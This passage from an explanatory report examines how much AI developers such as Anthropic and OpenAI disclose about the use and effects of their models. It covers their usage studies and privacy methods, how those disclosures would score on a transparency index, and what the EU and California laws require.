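Of the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index, one told the index team that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, and a third said that its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason. The seven that declined outright were 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia.

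The objection about business customers is hard to accept as a general rule, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, but it is more reasonable for particular questions, such as the names of a company's largest customers. Being too busy is a believable reason at a small company, but would be a weak one at Apple or Microsoft. Participants had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request, and often needed approval from several departments.

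Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Pratt and Tanjaya write that monitoring usage logs is not currently technically feasible for these developers. They suggest app makers and hosting platforms may be better placed to report on use. They also propose studying digital "fingerprints" that would help developers trace their models after release, but found no company using watermarks or identifiers in this way. A year later, Partnership on AI found that practical difficulties were still hindering reporting on open models.

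The objection was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because an open-weight developer can earn several points in the 2025 index by explaining what it cannot see. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also run popular consumer apps, so they can see some of the use of their models. The three earned none of their combined 15 points on Usage Data. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not write their own reports, and may have missed some points because they had never published such explanations. Meta did write its own report, and could have described use in its own apps and explained what it could not see elsewhere.

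## What do developers publish about use elsewhere, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about what people do with Claude and ChatGPT, and OpenAI publishes much more now than when the index last scored it. Most of their figures are shares, rankings and growth rates rather than totals, and describe products rather than individual models. The AI laws of the EU and California don't require developers to tell the public how much people use their models, and neither do the commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. The EU's law on online platforms does require user numbers, and it already covers part of ChatGPT.

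### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's usage research began with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 and tried out on a million conversations. It lets analysts see patterns of use without reading anyone's chats:

1. Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. The system converts the summaries into numbers that capture their meaning, and groups similar ones.
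3. Claude gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
5. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to specific tasks.

If a tenant asks for help with a letter about mold, for instance, an analyst might see only a group called "drafting letters about housing disputes" and its share of all conversations. This protection also hides rare uses, some of which may be the most dangerous. Claude sorts the conversations, so the results include its mistakes.

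Anthropic uses the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For the September 2025 edition, it took a random sample of about a million conversations from early August, matched them to a U.S. Labor Department list of occupations and tasks, and inferred locations from IP addresses, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). The *Anthropic Economic Index report* for that month was the first edition with geographic data, covering more than 150 countries and every U.S. state. It divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 4% of the use and 2% of the people would score 2. The score shows where Claude is unusually popular, but not how many people use it there.

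The next two editions followed the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 work tasks in data from November 2025, and the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations sampled. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covered February 5 to 12. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reported that this sample contained a million conversations, drawn from Claude's website and the service programmers use to build on the model.

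Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows how a sample from a single week can mislead. By then the company was sampling continuously, and it found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the U.S. tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from February would have missed nearly all of that increase.

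The June edition also classifies what people get from a conversation. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. The main text does not give the total number of conversations. The programming data cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, which leaves out businesses that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Since then, Anthropic has published narrower studies. In one from November 2026, which covered 207,049 sessions of research use, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

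### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Automated classifiers sorted a representative sample of conversations, and nearly 80% fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put the sample at 1.5 million conversations and the number of weekly users at 700 million.

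The study also reported a total of about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. This is the kind of figure developers would disclose under the index's "amount of usage" indicator, though it covers only the consumer product and combines all the models behind it.

In 2026, OpenAI turned this work into a regular release called Signals. The first version used 100,000 messages a month from adults with individual accounts, according to OpenAI's guide to the data. Classifiers labeled each message by topic, whether it concerned work, and whether the user was asking for something, having something done or expressing a thought. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

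OpenAI uses a stricter privacy method than dropping small groups. It adds random noise to its counts before calculating shares, a technique known as differential privacy. To find the share of messages from people with typically masculine names, it counts the messages from each group of names, adds noise to both counts, and calculates the share from the noisy counts. The amount of noise depends on how much a single message could change the results. In the first version, one message could count toward at most 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its largest combined effect was √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87.

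The guarantee has a strength of ε = 2, which means that adding or removing one message can change the odds of any published result by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a very small chance of failure. The guarantee applies to messages rather than people, so someone who sends hundreds of messages about the same illness gets less protection than someone who sends one.

Every number in the first version is a share or a rank. Privacy can't be the reason for leaving out totals, since a monthly total in the billions, with a little noise added, would reveal practically nothing about any one message. Rankings also don't show how much countries differ. The country in tenth place might send nearly as many messages per person as the leader, or half as many.

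OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) added more detail by country. It compared the rankings of 144 countries between the first and second quarters, and reported what share of messages in 126 countries involved images or other media. The worldwide share was 7.8%. Among users in France and Czechia who gave their age, the share of messages from people aged 35 or older rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

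Developers publish even fewer absolute figures about business customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported that the number of weekly Codex users in legal work had grown 108-fold since February, which could mean growth from 10 people to 1,080, or from 1,000 to 108,000. It also reported that the heaviest-using tenth of companies generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical companies, up from 2.6 times in January. This ratio measures the gap between the two groups but not the size of either.

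#### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI published its most useful disclosure about possible harm in October 2025. It estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in how they are measured could change the estimates considerably.

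In this case the total number of users was also available. ChatGPT had 700 million a week, so 0.15% is about a million people. A reader who saw only the percentage might well have dismissed it. The figures still don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway.

### Who counts users, and of what?

OpenAI gave its most recent total for ChatGPT in August 2026, when it said that "more than 1 billion people" use it. It did not say whether it was counting weekly users, monthly users or everyone who has ever used it. In 2025, Google reported 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app, and Meta announced a billion monthly users of its assistant, Meta AI. These totals can't be added together, because many people use more than one assistant. They also don't measure the use of any particular model, because a company can change the model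 behind its assistant without any change in the number of users.

Microsoft has tried to measure AI use across companies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses anonymized data from Windows computers to estimate the share of people in each country who use AI. It corrects for outliers and for people who use both a computer and a phone, then multiplies the share by the working-age population to estimate the number of users.

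The estimate depends on how well Windows users represent everyone else, and they are probably least representative in countries where most people go online only by phone. Windows users can also decline to send the data. The estimate is useful for tracking where AI is adopted, but it combines the products of many developers, so it can't supply the usage data missing from any one developer's disclosures.

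### Would OpenAI's data earn points on the index?

Signals is probably the fullest of these releases. According to *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), it has monthly data over more than two years, covers individual countries, and comes as files that anyone can reuse with attribution. The table checks the individual-account data and OpenAI's figure of a billion users against the questions on use and effects. The judgments follow a plain reading of the scoring notes, and the index team might decide some differently.

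| Indicator | Edition | Point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reports | 2023 | Probably | Monthly shares by topic, purpose and type of account |
| Geographic statistics | Both | Probably | Country rankings, with topics and ages for many countries |
| Monitoring mechanism | 2023 | Doubtful | Explains how OpenAI classifies messages on individual accounts, but not on other channels |
| Affected individuals | 2023 | No | The billion users exclude people who use other companies' products built on OpenAI's models |
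| Downstream applications; affected market sectors | 2023 | No | Nothing on products built by others |
| Redress mechanism | 2023 | No | Not covered |
| Classification of usage data | 2025 | Probably | Downloadable data that sort messages into categories |
| Distribution channels with usage data | 2025 | Doubtful | Covers ChatGPT, without a list of the main channels |
| Amount of usage | 2025 | No | Shares and ranks only |
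| Data retention and deletion policy | 2025 | No | OpenAI earned this point with a separate policy |
| Users of internal products and services | 2025 | No | One total, with no monthly figure for each product |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | 2025 | No | Business accounts are in a separate release, with no common total |
| The other five Impact indicators | 2025 | No | No lists of products, customers or contracts, and no assessment of benefits |

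Signals would probably have earned two of the seven points in 2023, when no developer earned either. On the 2025 questions, it would raise OpenAI's Usage Data score from one point to three, or 60%, the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's Impact score would not change.

This assumes that the scorers accept data on a product in place of data on a flagship model, which they appear to do. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader on usage data partly because of the 2024 Clio study, which came out before Claude 4, its 2025 flagship. But use of a product can differ greatly from use of a particular model. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, its Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of other Claude conversations, so a study of chats alone would give a poor picture of how people use Opus.

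The missing message total matters more. Multiplying the 7.8% share for images and other media by the 18 billion weekly messages of July 2025 gives about 1.4 billion a week. But the share is from 2026, and if traffic has doubled since the total was published, the figure would be 2.8 billion. OpenAI could settle this by adding the total message count for each month to its files.

### Effects on people who don't use the model

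Usage logs cover only people who use a model, so developers have to use surveys to learn about anyone else. Anthropic has started to do this. In its June 2026 report, it linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their conversations. Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job in the next year, and more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. The survey therefore gives some information about people who may never have used Claude, but only through other people's predictions, and the sample over-represents programmers and managers.

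Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives more direct evidence of effects. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Usage data doesn't include people who miss out on a job because AI has led a company to stop hiring. Interviews can reveal such effects but can't show how common they are, and companies that agree to talk to their supplier may not be typical.

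The index's questions would give Anthropic little credit for this work, since they deal mainly with users, products and customers.

### What companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use, and to discuss risks to society. This promise concerns what people should use a model for, so a company could keep it in full without disclosing what people actually use it for.

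Of the 16 companies that eventually signed, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about their commitment to protect model weights, another of these promises, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. A more specific promise about usage might have worked no better without someone to enforce it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and provide information to companies that build on their models. The documentation covers a model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how the developer distributes it, but not how much people use it. The main document developers must publish is a summary of the training data.

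Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports come closer to disclosing effects, but they go to a regulator, and the public may never see them. The number of registered users is one factor the European Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but the law doesn't require developers to publish that number.

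The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes slightly further: signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether they can make their documentation public. Even a company that published all of this documentation would not have to disclose usage figures. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the whole code by the time Wan and colleagues wrote, and xAI had signed part of it. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the code's 13 independent authors.

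California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows a similar division. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require them to disclose how many users their models have, or the fields and countries in which they are used. These omissions make sense in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, but they mean it does not cover most everyday effects.

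#### The rule for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act shows that a law can require at least some of this information. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Services with 45 million or more monthly EU users can face stricter duties, including audits and assessments of the risks they pose to society.

ChatGPT's search feature falls under this rule. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. OpenAI publishes this user count regularly, yet it earned only two of the index's twelve points on use and effects in 2025. Commercial sensitivity evidently didn't prevent publication once the law required it.

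The number covers only one feature in one region, and it doesn't show what people searched for or which model answered them. The Act's other reports deal mostly with how services handle illegal and prohibited content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, for example, describes blocked web addresses and action against accounts that break its rules.

Enforcement reports can give exact counts without showing much about use. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 12,614 reports of known child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026, and 2,018 of material that its classifier newly identified. Without the number of conversations or uploads over the same period, outsiders cannot tell how common such material is on Claude, or whether a rise in reports would mean more abuse, more users or better detection.
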